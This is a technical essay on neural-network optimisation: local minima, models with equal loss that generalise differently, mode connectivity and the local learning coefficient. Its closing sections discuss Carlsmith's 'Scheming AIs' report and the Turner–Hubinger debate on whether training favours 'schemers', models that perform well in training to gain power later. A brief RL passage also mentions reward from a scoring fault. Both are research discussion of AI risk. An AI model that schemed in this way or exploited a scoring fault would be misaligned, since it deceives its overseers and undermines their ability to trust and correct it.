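None of these theorems covers a large language model. The zero-loss results don't apply because such a model usually has far fewer parameters than training examples. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter. Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2023), in *On non-approximability of zero loss global L² minimizers by gradient descent*, show that a network with too few parameters for its data can reach zero squared error only on special datasets. The question for a language model is therefore whether training ends well above the lowest loss the model could reach, which nobody knows.

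Recent work on transformers mostly describes points where training stalls temporarily and then improves. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, studied a simplified transformer trained to predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones, using statistics of the text in its context. They proved that solutions using too few preceding tokens are nearly stationary points. In their experiments, networks paused at these simpler solutions and then jumped to better ones. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that transformers on a plateau have often already learned part of the task. Their outputs repeat the same token, and their internal representations of different positions become nearly parallel. Such a network would look stuck if examined only at that point, even if it is only a few thousand steps from the solution.

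Some plateaus come from the learning rate schedule. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained language models with 93 and 170 million parameters and found that the loss surface is extremely sharp early in training. Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the sharpest curvature, so raising the rate too quickly causes spikes and plateaus, which a slower increase avoids. Their theory of late training assumes that the model is already close to a global minimum, so it isn't evidence that language models reach one.

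Choi, Wang and Huang (2026) come closest to a guarantee in *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models*. Their model predicts the next token from the current one alone and lacks attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions. It represents each token by lists of learned numbers that are much shorter than the vocabulary. They prove that training is very likely to remove more than seven-eighths of the gap between uniform guessing and the best possible predictions. Within the region that training reaches, any point where a larger gap remains and there is almost no gradient still has a direction in which the loss surface curves downwards. The random noise they add to every training step then pushes the parameters away from that point.

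The proof assumes that the true probabilities follow a simple pattern and that training uses the exact average loss. The guarantee also only reaches seven-eighths, so a weak feature could easily be missing. Choi and colleagues cite work by Makkuva and colleagues in which a transformer trained on sequences of two symbols can converge to a local minimum, depending on the data and the starting weights.

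On this evidence, large language models probably don't end up in minima so bad that they miss the main patterns in their data. Their final loss may well be a little above the best attainable, and no one could tell. For the intended objective, it matters which abilities account for that small excess, and we can't learn that from theorems about the average loss.

### A task on which most runs got stuck

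Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024), in *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, give an unusually clear example of training that stops at a wrong solution. They wanted a network to read handwritten letters without labels. The images followed the order of letters in English Wikipedia, with the pixels of every image scrambled in the same way, and the only help was a table of how often each letter follows each other letter in English. The network guesses the letter in one image, and the table turns this guess into a prediction for the next image. The loss is low when that prediction matches the network's own guess for the next image more closely than its guesses for other images.

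This loss can go below zero. It started at about 0.4 nats, and most runs stopped at around −0.2, where the networks had failed to match images to the right letters. Changing the optimiser or how the starting weights were chosen did not help. Yet when Pickett and colleagues "cheated" by training the same network on labelled images, the label-free loss fell to about −0.7.

Pickett and colleagues recognised the failure because they knew of a better solution. Without that comparison, the stuck runs would have looked acceptable, because a curve that falls from 0.4 to −0.2 and levels off does not show that a further improvement of 0.5 nats is possible.

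Their evidence that the runs were in true local minima is weaker. They followed straight lines from random starting weights to the best network they had found, and the loss rose at some point on most of these lines. This suggests that the loss surface is uneven, but training doesn't have to follow a straight line, so a rise doesn't prove that it was stuck. They conjecture that the difficulty comes from the number of possible matchings. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to pair 26 kinds of image with 26 letters, and a network that has mixed up several letters may have to pass through worse pairings to reach the right one.

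To fix this, they trained 64 networks from different random starts and kept the one with the lowest training loss. On average over ten repetitions, the chosen network classified 82.1% of new letters correctly, almost the same as the 82.3% for a network trained with labels. Guessing would give 3.8%. Restarts can also show that some runs got stuck, even when nobody knows the answer, because other runs may finish with a much lower loss. But all the restarts might get stuck at about the same loss, and pre-training a large language model 64 times would be too expensive.

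In this task, runs that got stuck missed the intended objective, because Pickett and colleagues had designed a loss that correct reading would minimise. But a forecaster who knew that a loss of −0.7 was attainable could identify the failed runs from their final loss alone. Knowing that these runs were in local minima would mainly help in choosing a remedy, since it favours restarting over training for longer.

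### Why reinforcement learning is more exposed

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out behaviours, and training makes those that earn more reward more likely. Getting stuck is therefore a greater risk than in supervised learning, where the label supplies the right answer no matter how low a probability the network assigned to it.

Suppose a network turns raw scores into probabilities with a softmax, the standard function for this, and gives the correct class a probability p. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the score of the correct class has size 1 − p, so the pull towards the right answer is strongest when the network is most wrong. An agent that chooses behaviour i with probability pᵢ and earns reward rᵢ for it has an expected reward of J = Σpᵢrᵢ. The slope of J with respect to the score of behaviour i is

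pᵢ(rᵢ − J).

The factor pᵢ makes the pull weakest for behaviours that the agent rarely tries. In a maze, for example, turning left might earn a reward of 1, while turning right leads past twenty forks and earns 10 only if the agent takes the correct branch at every fork. An agent that chooses branches at random gets all twenty right about once in a million attempts. If the agent usually goes left, J is about 1, and a behaviour worth 10 with a probability of one in a million has a slope of only 0.000009. In supervised learning, the slope for a class with the same probability would be almost 1.

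That tiny slope is an average over all possible episodes, which training estimates from the episodes the agent has actually run. Until one of those ends with the larger reward, they contain no evidence in favour of the long route, and each rewarded left turn makes right turns rarer. The classifier's photographs of cubes stay in the training set whatever the classifier does, but an agent's behaviour determines which data it gets, so getting stuck can reinforce itself.

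The agent is not necessarily at a local optimum, because the exact average slope still points towards the long route. In practice, it will keep its current behaviour unless the designers make the better behaviour more likely, for example by rewarding partial progress, encouraging exploration or starting from human demonstrations. That could be a mistake, though, because the 10 points might come from a fault in the scoring that the designers overlooked.

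### Is a stuck run capable but misaligned?

Edouard Harris (2020) proposed a more direct link between local minima and alignment in *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*. He treated gradient descent itself, rather than the network, as the optimiser whose objective might be wrong. Its designers give it the training loss to minimise, and Harris assumed for the sake of argument that this loss captures everything they want. But gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, including at saddle points and poor local minima. Harris concluded that its true objective is to bring the gradient to zero, and that it lowers the loss as a side effect.

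Harris compared three optimisers. Optimiser A gradually reduces its learning rate and converges to a global minimum. B differs from A only in its starting parameters, and converges to a poor local minimum. Both drive the gradient to zero, so Harris called them equally capable, but he called A better aligned because its loss is lower. C starts where A does but keeps a constant learning rate, so it circles the global minimum without settling. He called C less capable than A because it reduces the gradient less, and therefore the loss less too.

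In his definitions, an optimiser's capability is how much it improves its own objective over a long run. Its alignment is the improvement in the objective its designers gave it, divided by the improvement in its own. The designers' success is the product of the two. Harris pointed out the odd consequence that adding units to a network makes gradient descent better aligned without systematically making it more capable.

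Harris later commented under the post that the form he had given for the true objective was wrong and that he was working on a correction. The two-parameter example with σ = 1 shows the problem. The loss is ½(1 − ab)², and each component of the gradient has size a(1 − a²) when a = b.

| a = b | Loss | Size of each gradient component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
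| 0.577 | 0.222 | 0.385 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.171 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

When gradient descent starts from a = b = 0.01, each component of the gradient grows about 38-fold before it starts to shrink, and the loss falls by more than half in that time. A procedure that minimised the gradient would move in the opposite direction, to the saddle point at the origin, which is only 0.014 away and where the gradient is zero.

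In general, the gradient can grow while the loss falls. Under gradient flow the loss never rises, but half the squared length of the gradient g changes at the rate −gᵀHg, where H is now the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. This rate is positive wherever the loss curves downwards along the gradient. Gradient descent therefore reduces the loss locally and stops where the gradient is zero, but it doesn't always shrink the gradient along the way.

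Part of Harris's argument still holds because of the stopping condition. Checking only whether the gradient has vanished can't distinguish A from B, so a vanished gradient is no evidence of a low loss. His comparison also separates two kinds of shortfall by their remedies, since C needs smaller steps and B needs a new starting point or a different network.

His word "misaligned" is harder to defend. In B's case it just means optimisation error. By his definitions, the training runs that failed on handwriting recognition were capable but misaligned. But the networks they produced could not tell letters apart, so they had no competence to direct at a wrong goal.

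## How differently can models with the same training loss behave?

Knowing the attainable loss was enough to identify the failed runs in the handwriting task, but it doesn't help distinguish between two networks that both fit their training data perfectly. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent), Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) deliberately produced such pairs. In one pair, both networks classified every training image correctly, but one made almost three times as many mistakes as the other on new images.

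### A perfect fit from a bad start

To create a bad starting point, the researchers copied every training image several times, blanked out some pixels in each copy and gave each copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorised these labels, then continued training it on the original images with the true labels. For comparison, they trained another network on the true labels, starting from ordinary random weights.

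The experiments covered four kinds of network and four image collections. The table shows the results for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs. Data augmentation means training on randomly cropped and flipped versions of the photographs. Weight regularisation adds a penalty for large weights, and momentum carries part of each step into the next.

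| Training on the true labels | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight regularisation | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and weight regularisation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

In every row, accuracy on the training photographs was above 99.99% from both starting points.

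The 56% network is not stuck in a bad local minimum. It gives the correct class the highest score on every training photograph, so multiplying all its scores by a number slightly above 1 widens the gap between the correct class and the others, which lowers the cross-entropy. A large enough multiplier brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The network can make this change by scaling up its last layer, so some small change to its weights always lowers the loss. Slow convergence doesn't explain the result either, because training reached 100% accuracy about as quickly from the bad start as from the random one.

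Liu and colleagues also measured how far each network's weights moved, as a fraction of the size of the final weights. With plain SGD, this distance was 0.95 from the random start but only 0.21 from the bad one, because a small change to the memorising network was enough to fit the true labels. With all three aids, the distance from the bad start was 12.4. Regularisation inflates this figure by shrinking the final weights, whose size is the divisor. A ratio of 12.4 means that the starting weights were at least 11.4 times as large as the final ones, so most of the movement may have been shrinkage.

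Regularisation and augmentation change what training minimises, so it is not too surprising that they lead to a different solution. Momentum changes neither the loss nor the data, yet it removed nearly all of the difference by itself. So even when the network, data, loss and starting weights are fixed, the way training updates the weights can determine how well the network works on new images.

Nobody would normally start by training on random labels, and ordinary random starts gave very similar results, with test accuracy varying by about 0.2 percentage points between runs. The experiment therefore shows that a network can fit its training data perfectly and still perform poorly on test data, but it can't show how often this happens in practice. The bad network is also easy to detect with an ordinary test set.

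### Language models with equal pre-training loss

A test set from the same source doesn't always reveal the difference. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied language models that predicted held-out text almost equally well but differed in how useful they were for other tasks. (The first author is a different Liu.) They wanted models close to the lowest attainable loss, which is unknown for natural text, so they generated artificial text whose true probabilities they could compute. For sentences from a randomly constructed grammar, the lowest attainable loss was 3.196 nats.

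They pre-trained two transformers with 235 million parameters to fill in missing symbols in these sentences. They trained one normally and gave the other an additional objective designed to make its internal features less useful without changing its predictions. They then froze both models and trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on their features to recover parts of each sentence's grammatical structure. They also constructed a "lookup table", an imaginary model whose features are the true probabilities for each missing symbol.

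| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training that spoils the features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss and the worst results.

Performance on the later tasks also differed without sabotage. Models kept improving on these tasks after their pre-training loss had levelled off, and larger models beat smaller ones with nearly the same loss by up to 6.9 percentage points on the grammar data.

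Any model that reaches the lowest possible pre-training loss must output the true probabilities, so all such models make the same predictions about the pre-training text. They differ in how they represent the text internally, which matters only when someone uses their features for another task. The shape classifier trained on data with 100% agreement between colour and shape is different, because the colour rule and the shape rule give different answers for a blue cube.

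Liu, Xie and colleagues found that models at flatter minima of the loss surface performed better. They measured flatness by adding up the curvature in every direction, so a lower total means a flatter minimum. The ordinary model had a total of 8.0 and scored 55.7% on a third task, while the spoiled model had a total of 19.3 and scored 50.2%.

They also explain why training would find flatter minima. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss on each random batch still changes the parameters even when the average loss can't fall further. If the best solutions form a smooth, connected surface and the learning rate is very small, these changes gradually move the model along that surface towards points with lower total curvature.

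But flatness can't be a general measure of how a model behaves. In the two-parameter example with σ = 1, a network with a = b = 1 computes the same function as one with a = 10 and b = 0.1, but the total curvature at a minimum, a² + b², is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. The experiments also used simplified text and tested the models on data from the same source. Liu, Xie and colleagues say that reaching the lowest loss on real large-scale text currently takes too much compute.

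### A hundred copies of BERT

Models can differ even without a bad start or sabotage. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

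On held-out examples from the same source, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average. McCoy and his co-authors then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset of sentences on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. This often works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%. Most copies therefore relied heavily on the shortcut, and even the best did not reliably distinguish subject from object.

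McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many "equally attractive" local minima and that chance determines which one each copy reaches. This is a conjecture, because they compared the copies' accuracy and did not map the loss surface. If they are right, these minima are not bad in the sense of the previous section, because no copy missed a much better fit to the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the pre-training as well. They trained five large BERT models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times. Accuracy on the ordinary test of implication again stayed within about one percentage point. The rank correlation between this accuracy and accuracy on HANS was only 0.07, so the ordinary score would have been little help in finding the copy that handled HANS best.

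They also fine-tuned the models to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. Then, using sentences where grammar alone determines the answer, they measured the correlation between each model's treatment of "he" and "she" and the actual share of women in each occupation. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pre-training run tended to have similar correlations, which suggests that pre-training had already introduced part of the variation.

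Image classifiers showed the same pattern. Fifty copies of a standard classifier, trained with different seeds, had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A larger model, pre-trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate, but its accuracy still varied about five times as much on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings as on ordinary ones.

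Some differences in test scores between runs are due only to which questions happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each of two BERT models on a task with a fairly small test set. For the smaller model, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21 points. The 15% of runs that scored best on the validation data beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test data. For the larger model, most of the variation was real, with a standard deviation of 2.24 points in test scores and an estimated 2.08 points in true accuracy. Test-set noise of this size could explain the small spread in ordinary accuracy among McCoy's copies, but not a range of 66 points.

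All these language models are small and old by current standards. The largest BERT had 340 million parameters, and its users fine-tuned it separately for each task. The experiments show that models with equal scores can behave very differently, but we can't infer from them how much two current frontier models trained from different seeds would differ.

### How well does pre-training loss predict later performance?

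Developers nevertheless compare models by their pre-training loss. According to *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), they usually assume that a lower loss means better performance on later tasks, and they use this assumption to make decisions such as which model to keep and when to stop training. Recent evidence supports the assumption over wide ranges of loss but includes exceptions among models with similar losses.

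The clearest support comes from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They pre-trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on different amounts of text. Some models trained on each document once, some trained on the same documents repeatedly, and others trained on a mixture of originals and paraphrases. When the researchers plotted performance on standard benchmarks against loss on held-out text, models of all sizes and all three kinds of training fell on a single curve. They conclude that held-out loss is "a sufficient statistic for downstream capability", meaning that once we know this loss, knowing the model's size and training data doesn't help us predict its capability.

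This conclusion is too strong as a general rule. For benchmarks that small models can hardly do, such as mathematics and programming, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. This measure is itself a kind of loss on text, so it is less surprising that it follows the loss on other text. They also chose the learning rate and weight decay to minimise held-out loss, so their comparison leaves out models with slightly worse loss because of different settings.

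In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained groups of models with up to 4 billion parameters, varying the weight decay within each group while keeping the architecture and the amount of text fixed. They then fine-tuned the models on a range of tasks, including six that required step-by-step reasoning. In one group, 1-billion-parameter models trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave a held-out loss of 2.6088. Raising it to 0.3 gave a slightly worse loss of 2.6208, and raising it to 1.0 gave 2.7064. After fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, both models with higher weight decay did noticeably better than the model with the usual value.

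Even so, Han and colleagues found that a lower loss tended to go with better results. They had at most ten models in each group, so they treat the correlations as suggestive. Linear classifiers also identified a text's topic or sentiment more accurately from the features of models trained with more weight decay. This fits the earlier experiments on artificial text, in which models with almost the same loss differed in how useful their features were. Han and colleagues add that for very large models trained for much longer, the benefit of a lower loss may outweigh the benefit of being easier to fine-tune.

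Changing the architecture can also weaken the relationship between training loss and downstream performance. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a 64-layer model with a 256-layer model half as wide. The wider model had a significantly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks.

These results are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Qin and colleagues varied size and data enough to move the loss a long way, while Han and colleagues and *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* looked at models that were already fairly close in quality. The loss is a good guide to whether a model is weak or strong, but a poor way to choose between two similar models, especially if somebody will fine-tune them afterwards. (Catastrophic overtraining, in which a model with a lower pre-training loss becomes worse after fine-tuning, is another example.)

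Almost all of this work measures how well models do on standard tasks. We can't infer from a close relationship between loss and benchmark scores whether a model will rely on a shortcut when it gets unfamiliar inputs. The 100 copies of BERT, for example, would all have had nearly the same accuracy on standard tasks.

### How many runs would reveal a wrong rule?

The most direct way to distinguish models with equal loss is to train several with different seeds and test them on shifted data, which differ from the training set in a way that matters for the models' use. For the shape classifier, these might be blue cubes and red spheres. If some runs fail and others succeed, the rule a model learns depends partly on chance, which is an example of path dependence.

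The number of runs matters a lot. Suppose that 20% of runs learn the wrong rule and that the test always detects it. A single run misses the problem with probability 0.8, and ten independent runs all miss it with probability

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

In general, if a share p of runs goes wrong, n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of runs that learn the wrong rule | Chance that ten runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
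|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 10.7% | 14 |
| 5% | 59.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 299 |

Ten clean runs are therefore only weak reassurance. If 26% of runs learned the wrong rule, all ten would still learn the right one about 5% of the time. An imperfect test makes the problem easier to miss. If 20% of runs learn the wrong rule and the test catches only half of those, it will find no failures in ten runs about 35% of the time.

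Studies often use about ten training runs. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Accuracy varied more between the copies on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten runs were enough to show this variation because it was common, but a fault that occurs in one run out of fifty would probably not have appeared.

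Repeating only the fine-tuning of a large language model takes less compute than repeating pre-training as well, but it would miss variation that comes from pre-training, such as the differences in how the BERT models treated gender. A developer with one finished model can still test it directly, which is what matters for deciding whether to use it. The result is only weak evidence of how another model trained by the same procedure would behave.

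Testers also need to know which shortcuts to look for. D'Amour and colleagues gave their language models a dozen tests for different shortcuts, and a model's result on one test was usually a poor predictor of its result on another. A model that handles swapped subjects and objects well might still fail on misleading negations.

### Straight lines between solutions

A different approach is to look at the loss between two trained models. If their parameters are θ₁ and θ₂, every point on the straight line between them has the form

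θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

We can build the network at each of these points and compute its loss. If the loss stays low along the whole line, the two models are linearly connected and lie in the same basin, a region of low loss with no ridge between them. If the loss rises in the middle, there is a barrier on the line. Researchers call the general subject mode connectivity.

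This method worked strikingly well on the 100 copies of BERT. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that did relatively well on misleading word overlap lay in one basin and those that failed badly lay in another. Grouping the models by connectivity gave essentially the same division as grouping them by behaviour on HANS. If this held generally, researchers could sort models into groups without having thought of the right test, though they would still need a test to find out which group had learned the better rule.

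A loss barrier between two trained models doesn't always mean that they behave differently. In the two-parameter model with σ = 1, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both give a loss of zero and compute the same function, yet the straight line between them passes through a = b = 0, where the loss is ½.

By contrast, the shape classifier can learn two rules that behave differently but have no loss barrier between them. Suppose a simple version computes the score us + vc, where s is +1 for cubes and −1 for spheres, c is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and a positive score means "cube". If colour always agrees with shape in training, s and c are equal and the score is (u + v)s. The shape rule u = 4, v = 0 and the colour rule u = 0, v = 4 then have the same loss. On the straight line between them, u + v is always 4, so the loss doesn't change. The two rules still disagree about every blue cube, which the colour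 rule classifies as a sphere.

The copies of BERT all began from the same pre-trained weights, so they were unlikely to end up as mirror images of each other like the first pair. That may be why a barrier between them was informative. Two models trained separately from random weights could easily have a barrier between them for reasons unrelated to their behaviour.

### The local learning coefficient

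The third approach studies the loss near a single solution. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can produce the same behaviour. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters near a given point.

Daniel Murfet, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, explained the coefficient to Filan with a simple case in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Suppose a model has ten parameters and the average loss near a minimum looks like a sum of ten squares, one for each parameter. Any change raises the loss, and the coefficient is 10/2 = 5. If only eight squares appear, two parameters can change without affecting the loss, and the coefficient is 8/2 = 4. A lower coefficient means the solution is less constrained and, in this sense,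 simpler.

The general definition of the coefficient, λ, uses the volume of the set of parameters near the minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss there. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰ when λ is 5, but only by 10⁸ when λ is 4. Unlike the total curvature, λ doesn't depend on how a network divides its weights between layers. In the two-parameter model, λ is ½ at both a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1.

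Volume matters in Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the parameters a probability and updates it as data arrive. With n training examples, a Bayesian learner approximately favours the solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the average loss of the solution. The first term grows faster than the second, so with enough data the learner switches from a simple solution to a more accurate one.

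Suppose, for illustration, that the shape rule's coefficient is 10 higher than the colour rule's. When colour agrees with shape in 98% of the photographs, the shape rule's loss is 0.098 nats lower, and the learner switches to it after about 660 photographs. At 99.9% agreement, the difference falls to about 0.008 nats, and the switch takes about 12,000 photographs. At 100%, the two rules have the same loss, so the learner never switches.

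Murfet said that applying results about Bayesian learning to gradient descent has no rigorous justification yet. He and his colleagues looked for similar changes in transformers with about 3 million parameters trained on ordinary text. Training went through four or five stages with qualitatively different behaviour, most of which were hard to see in the loss curve. Filan objected that the stages were slightly visible there. Murfet agreed, but said that interpreting those small bumps without the other measurements would have felt like guesswork. He was also unsure whether the idea applies to very large models.

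This evidence concerns changes during training. It is harder to predict which of two finished models with equal loss has learned the intended rule, because a low coefficient means only that a solution is simple in a particular mathematical sense. In the illustration with 100% agreement, the Bayesian learner keeps the colour rule because that rule has the lower coefficient. This would have been the right choice if the designers had wanted to sort by colour.

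## Does it follow that training produces whatever would lower the loss?

When two solutions have the same training loss, the loss can't determine which one training will produce. When the losses differ, many people assume that training will find the better one, and they use this assumption to forecast how future AI systems will behave. The argument compares two policies, meaning two ways of behaving that a network might learn:

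1. Policy A would achieve a lower loss than policy B.
2. Training selects for low loss.
3. Therefore, training will probably produce A rather than B.

### Where the argument can fail

In the training photographs for the classifier of cubes and spheres, colour agrees with shape 98% of the time. Policy A sorts by shape and has a loss of zero, while Policy B sorts by colour and has a loss of 0.098 nats. The first premise is true, but training may still not produce A.

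One possibility is that training ends too soon. Suppose the classifier again computes the score us + vc, with weight u on shape and v on colour, and learns colour first. At the very start, when it gives every photograph a probability of 0.5, the slope of the loss with respect to the shape weight has size 0.5. Once the colour weight has reached its best value, the predicted probability is off by 0.02 on 98% of the photographs and by 0.98 on the rest. The slope for the shape weight is then

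0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.039.

Learning colour has made the pull towards shape about 13 times weaker. At 99.9% agreement, it would be 250 times weaker. This simple classifier would still learn the shape rule eventually, but a training run with a fixed budget might end first.

Gradient descent follows the slope at the current parameters, so a better policy elsewhere has no influence on the next step. A bad local minimum would therefore keep training from reaching that policy. For example, the small ReLU networks that finished training with one unit out of place could all have represented a perfect solution.

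The argument also leaves out every policy except A and B. A network that sorts by colour and memorises the 200 exceptions has a loss of zero too, and in the warehouse it would do about as badly as B. So even a run that reaches the lowest possible loss might not produce A. Inductive bias determines whether such a run produces A or the memorising policy. A strong enough bias towards B could also outweigh B's extra 0.098 nats of loss.

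### Turner and Hubinger

This argument matters in Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training might produce "schemers", models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. In the comments on the report, alignment researchers Alex Turner and Evan Hubinger disagreed about how much anyone can infer from a lower loss.

Hubinger argued that working out how to do well in training is difficult, and that scheming might be the easiest way for a model to do it, because a model with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to work out what training rewards. Turner objected to what he took to be the underlying assumption, that future models will need such a low loss that training will weed out any model that doesn't try to do well. He said that people describe an algorithm in English, think of another that they believe would have a lower loss, and conclude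 that gradient descent will favour the second. In his view, "loss just does not constrain training that tightly". He cited early stopping, which developers use to save computation, and distillation, in which a network learns from another network's predictions. He also thought existing theory was too imprecise to support such fine comparisons.

Hubinger replied that he wasn't assuming a successful model must think about its training, and that an aligned model could do well without doing so. He said that training selects for some combination of low loss and inductive bias, and that although nobody knows the exact trade-off, we can hold one fixed and study the other. He preferred to fix performance at the level we expect of powerful future models and ask which solutions at that level the inductive biases favour.

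To see how this would work for the classifier, suppose we could express inductive bias as a penalty that is lower for solutions training finds more easily. The penalties below are invented.

| Policy | Training loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by shape | 0 | 10 |
| Sort by colour, but recognise half the exceptions | 0.056 | 8 |
| Sort by colour | 0.098 | 2 |
| Sort by colour and memorise all the exceptions | 0 | 40 |

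If we require a loss below 0.01, the shape rule is the simplest policy that qualifies. With a limit of 0.06, it is the half-way policy, and with a limit of 0.1, it is the plain colour rule. The method therefore gives a clear answer only if we know the limit quite precisely.

Fixing one quantity also gives different results from trading the two off. If training minimised the loss plus β times the cost, it would produce the shape rule for any β below about 0.012 and the colour rule for any β above that. It would never produce the half-way policy, even though that policy is best when the limit is 0.06. This result is compatible with Hubinger's claim, which was only that the separate problems are evidence about the joint one.

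Turner at first found this approach somewhat more reasonable, but said that most people who reason from low loss aren't this careful. He accused Hubinger of switching between a strong claim, that training selects models to minimise loss, and a weaker one, that studying loss and inductive bias together provides some evidence about what training tends to produce. Hubinger replied that people hold different views and that he was responsible only for his own. He thought it obvious that training selects for algorithms with low loss. Turner asked what we could predict from this claim, since each update only reduces the loss locally. He later withdrew his partial concession and denied that we know training selects on the combination Hubinger had described.

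Turner's last objection seems right for now, but experiments could test Hubinger's claim. If minimising the loss plus some explicit penalty gives the same networks as ordinary training, then that sum describes the training process well. Researchers would have to repeat the test for different kinds of network, because inductive bias depends on the network's design. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), recent findings trace the well-known preference for simple functions to ReLU units, and other units can give a network a different bias.

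### What distillation shows about the lowest loss

Early stopping supports Turner. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, describe the loss of a language model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, by the formula

L = E + (p/N^α + q/D^β)^γ.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other constants are positive numbers estimated from training runs. For a network of fixed size, the term q/D^β shrinks as the amount of text grows but never reaches zero. If the formula is right, every real run ends above the lowest loss its network could reach.

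The evidence from distillation is more mixed. In distillation, a "student" network learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" network gives to every possible next token, rather than learning only from the actual next token. Turner claimed that a student with a larger teacher reaches a substantially lower loss than the same network trained to convergence in the ordinary way. That would mean ordinary training misses a much better solution even with plenty of time.

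Busbridge and colleagues tested distillation on language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text. Distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training when a suitable teacher already existed and the student's budget was modest. Above a certain budget, which was higher for larger students, ordinary training did as well or better. They concluded that distillation can't beat ordinary training when both have enough data or computing power. For language models, this contradicts Turner's claim about training to convergence, but it supports his broader point about runs with limited budgets.

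This conclusion comes partly from extending a fitted formula to budgets that Busbridge and colleagues did not test, and they trained all their models on a single collection of English text. They also note that Beyer and colleagues found that, for images, distillation works best over very long training. Busbridge and colleagues aren't sure whether the results differ because the image experiments repeated a small set of data many times, while the language experiments repeated little.

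Even where distillation wins, ordinary training may have minimised its own loss well. The teacher had learned from different text, so its probabilities gave the student extra information. The comparison also used the loss on new text, which can be high because the training sample was small, even if the optimiser minimised the training loss perfectly.

A better teacher sometimes produced a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues reproduced this in a simple mathematical model, in which a large teacher learns patterns that the student can't represent and, as a result, is worse at the patterns that the student can represent. This is also a problem for the argument's first premise, because a policy that lowers a large network's loss may not be available to a smaller one.

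### How much slack does training leave?

Whether training produces A rather than B depends on how large a difference in loss must be before training reliably removes it. Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean the room that training leaves for models that earn less reward than they could. He compares training with little slack to a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits fall behind, and training with a lot of slack to a firm whose employees need to make some money only occasionally. An argument from a small difference in reward is therefore strong only when training has little slack.

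Carlsmith guessed that pre-training has less slack than fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and that developers might be able to reduce slack by training longer and on more data. He acknowledged that he couldn't define slack much more precisely and that the idea might be misleading.

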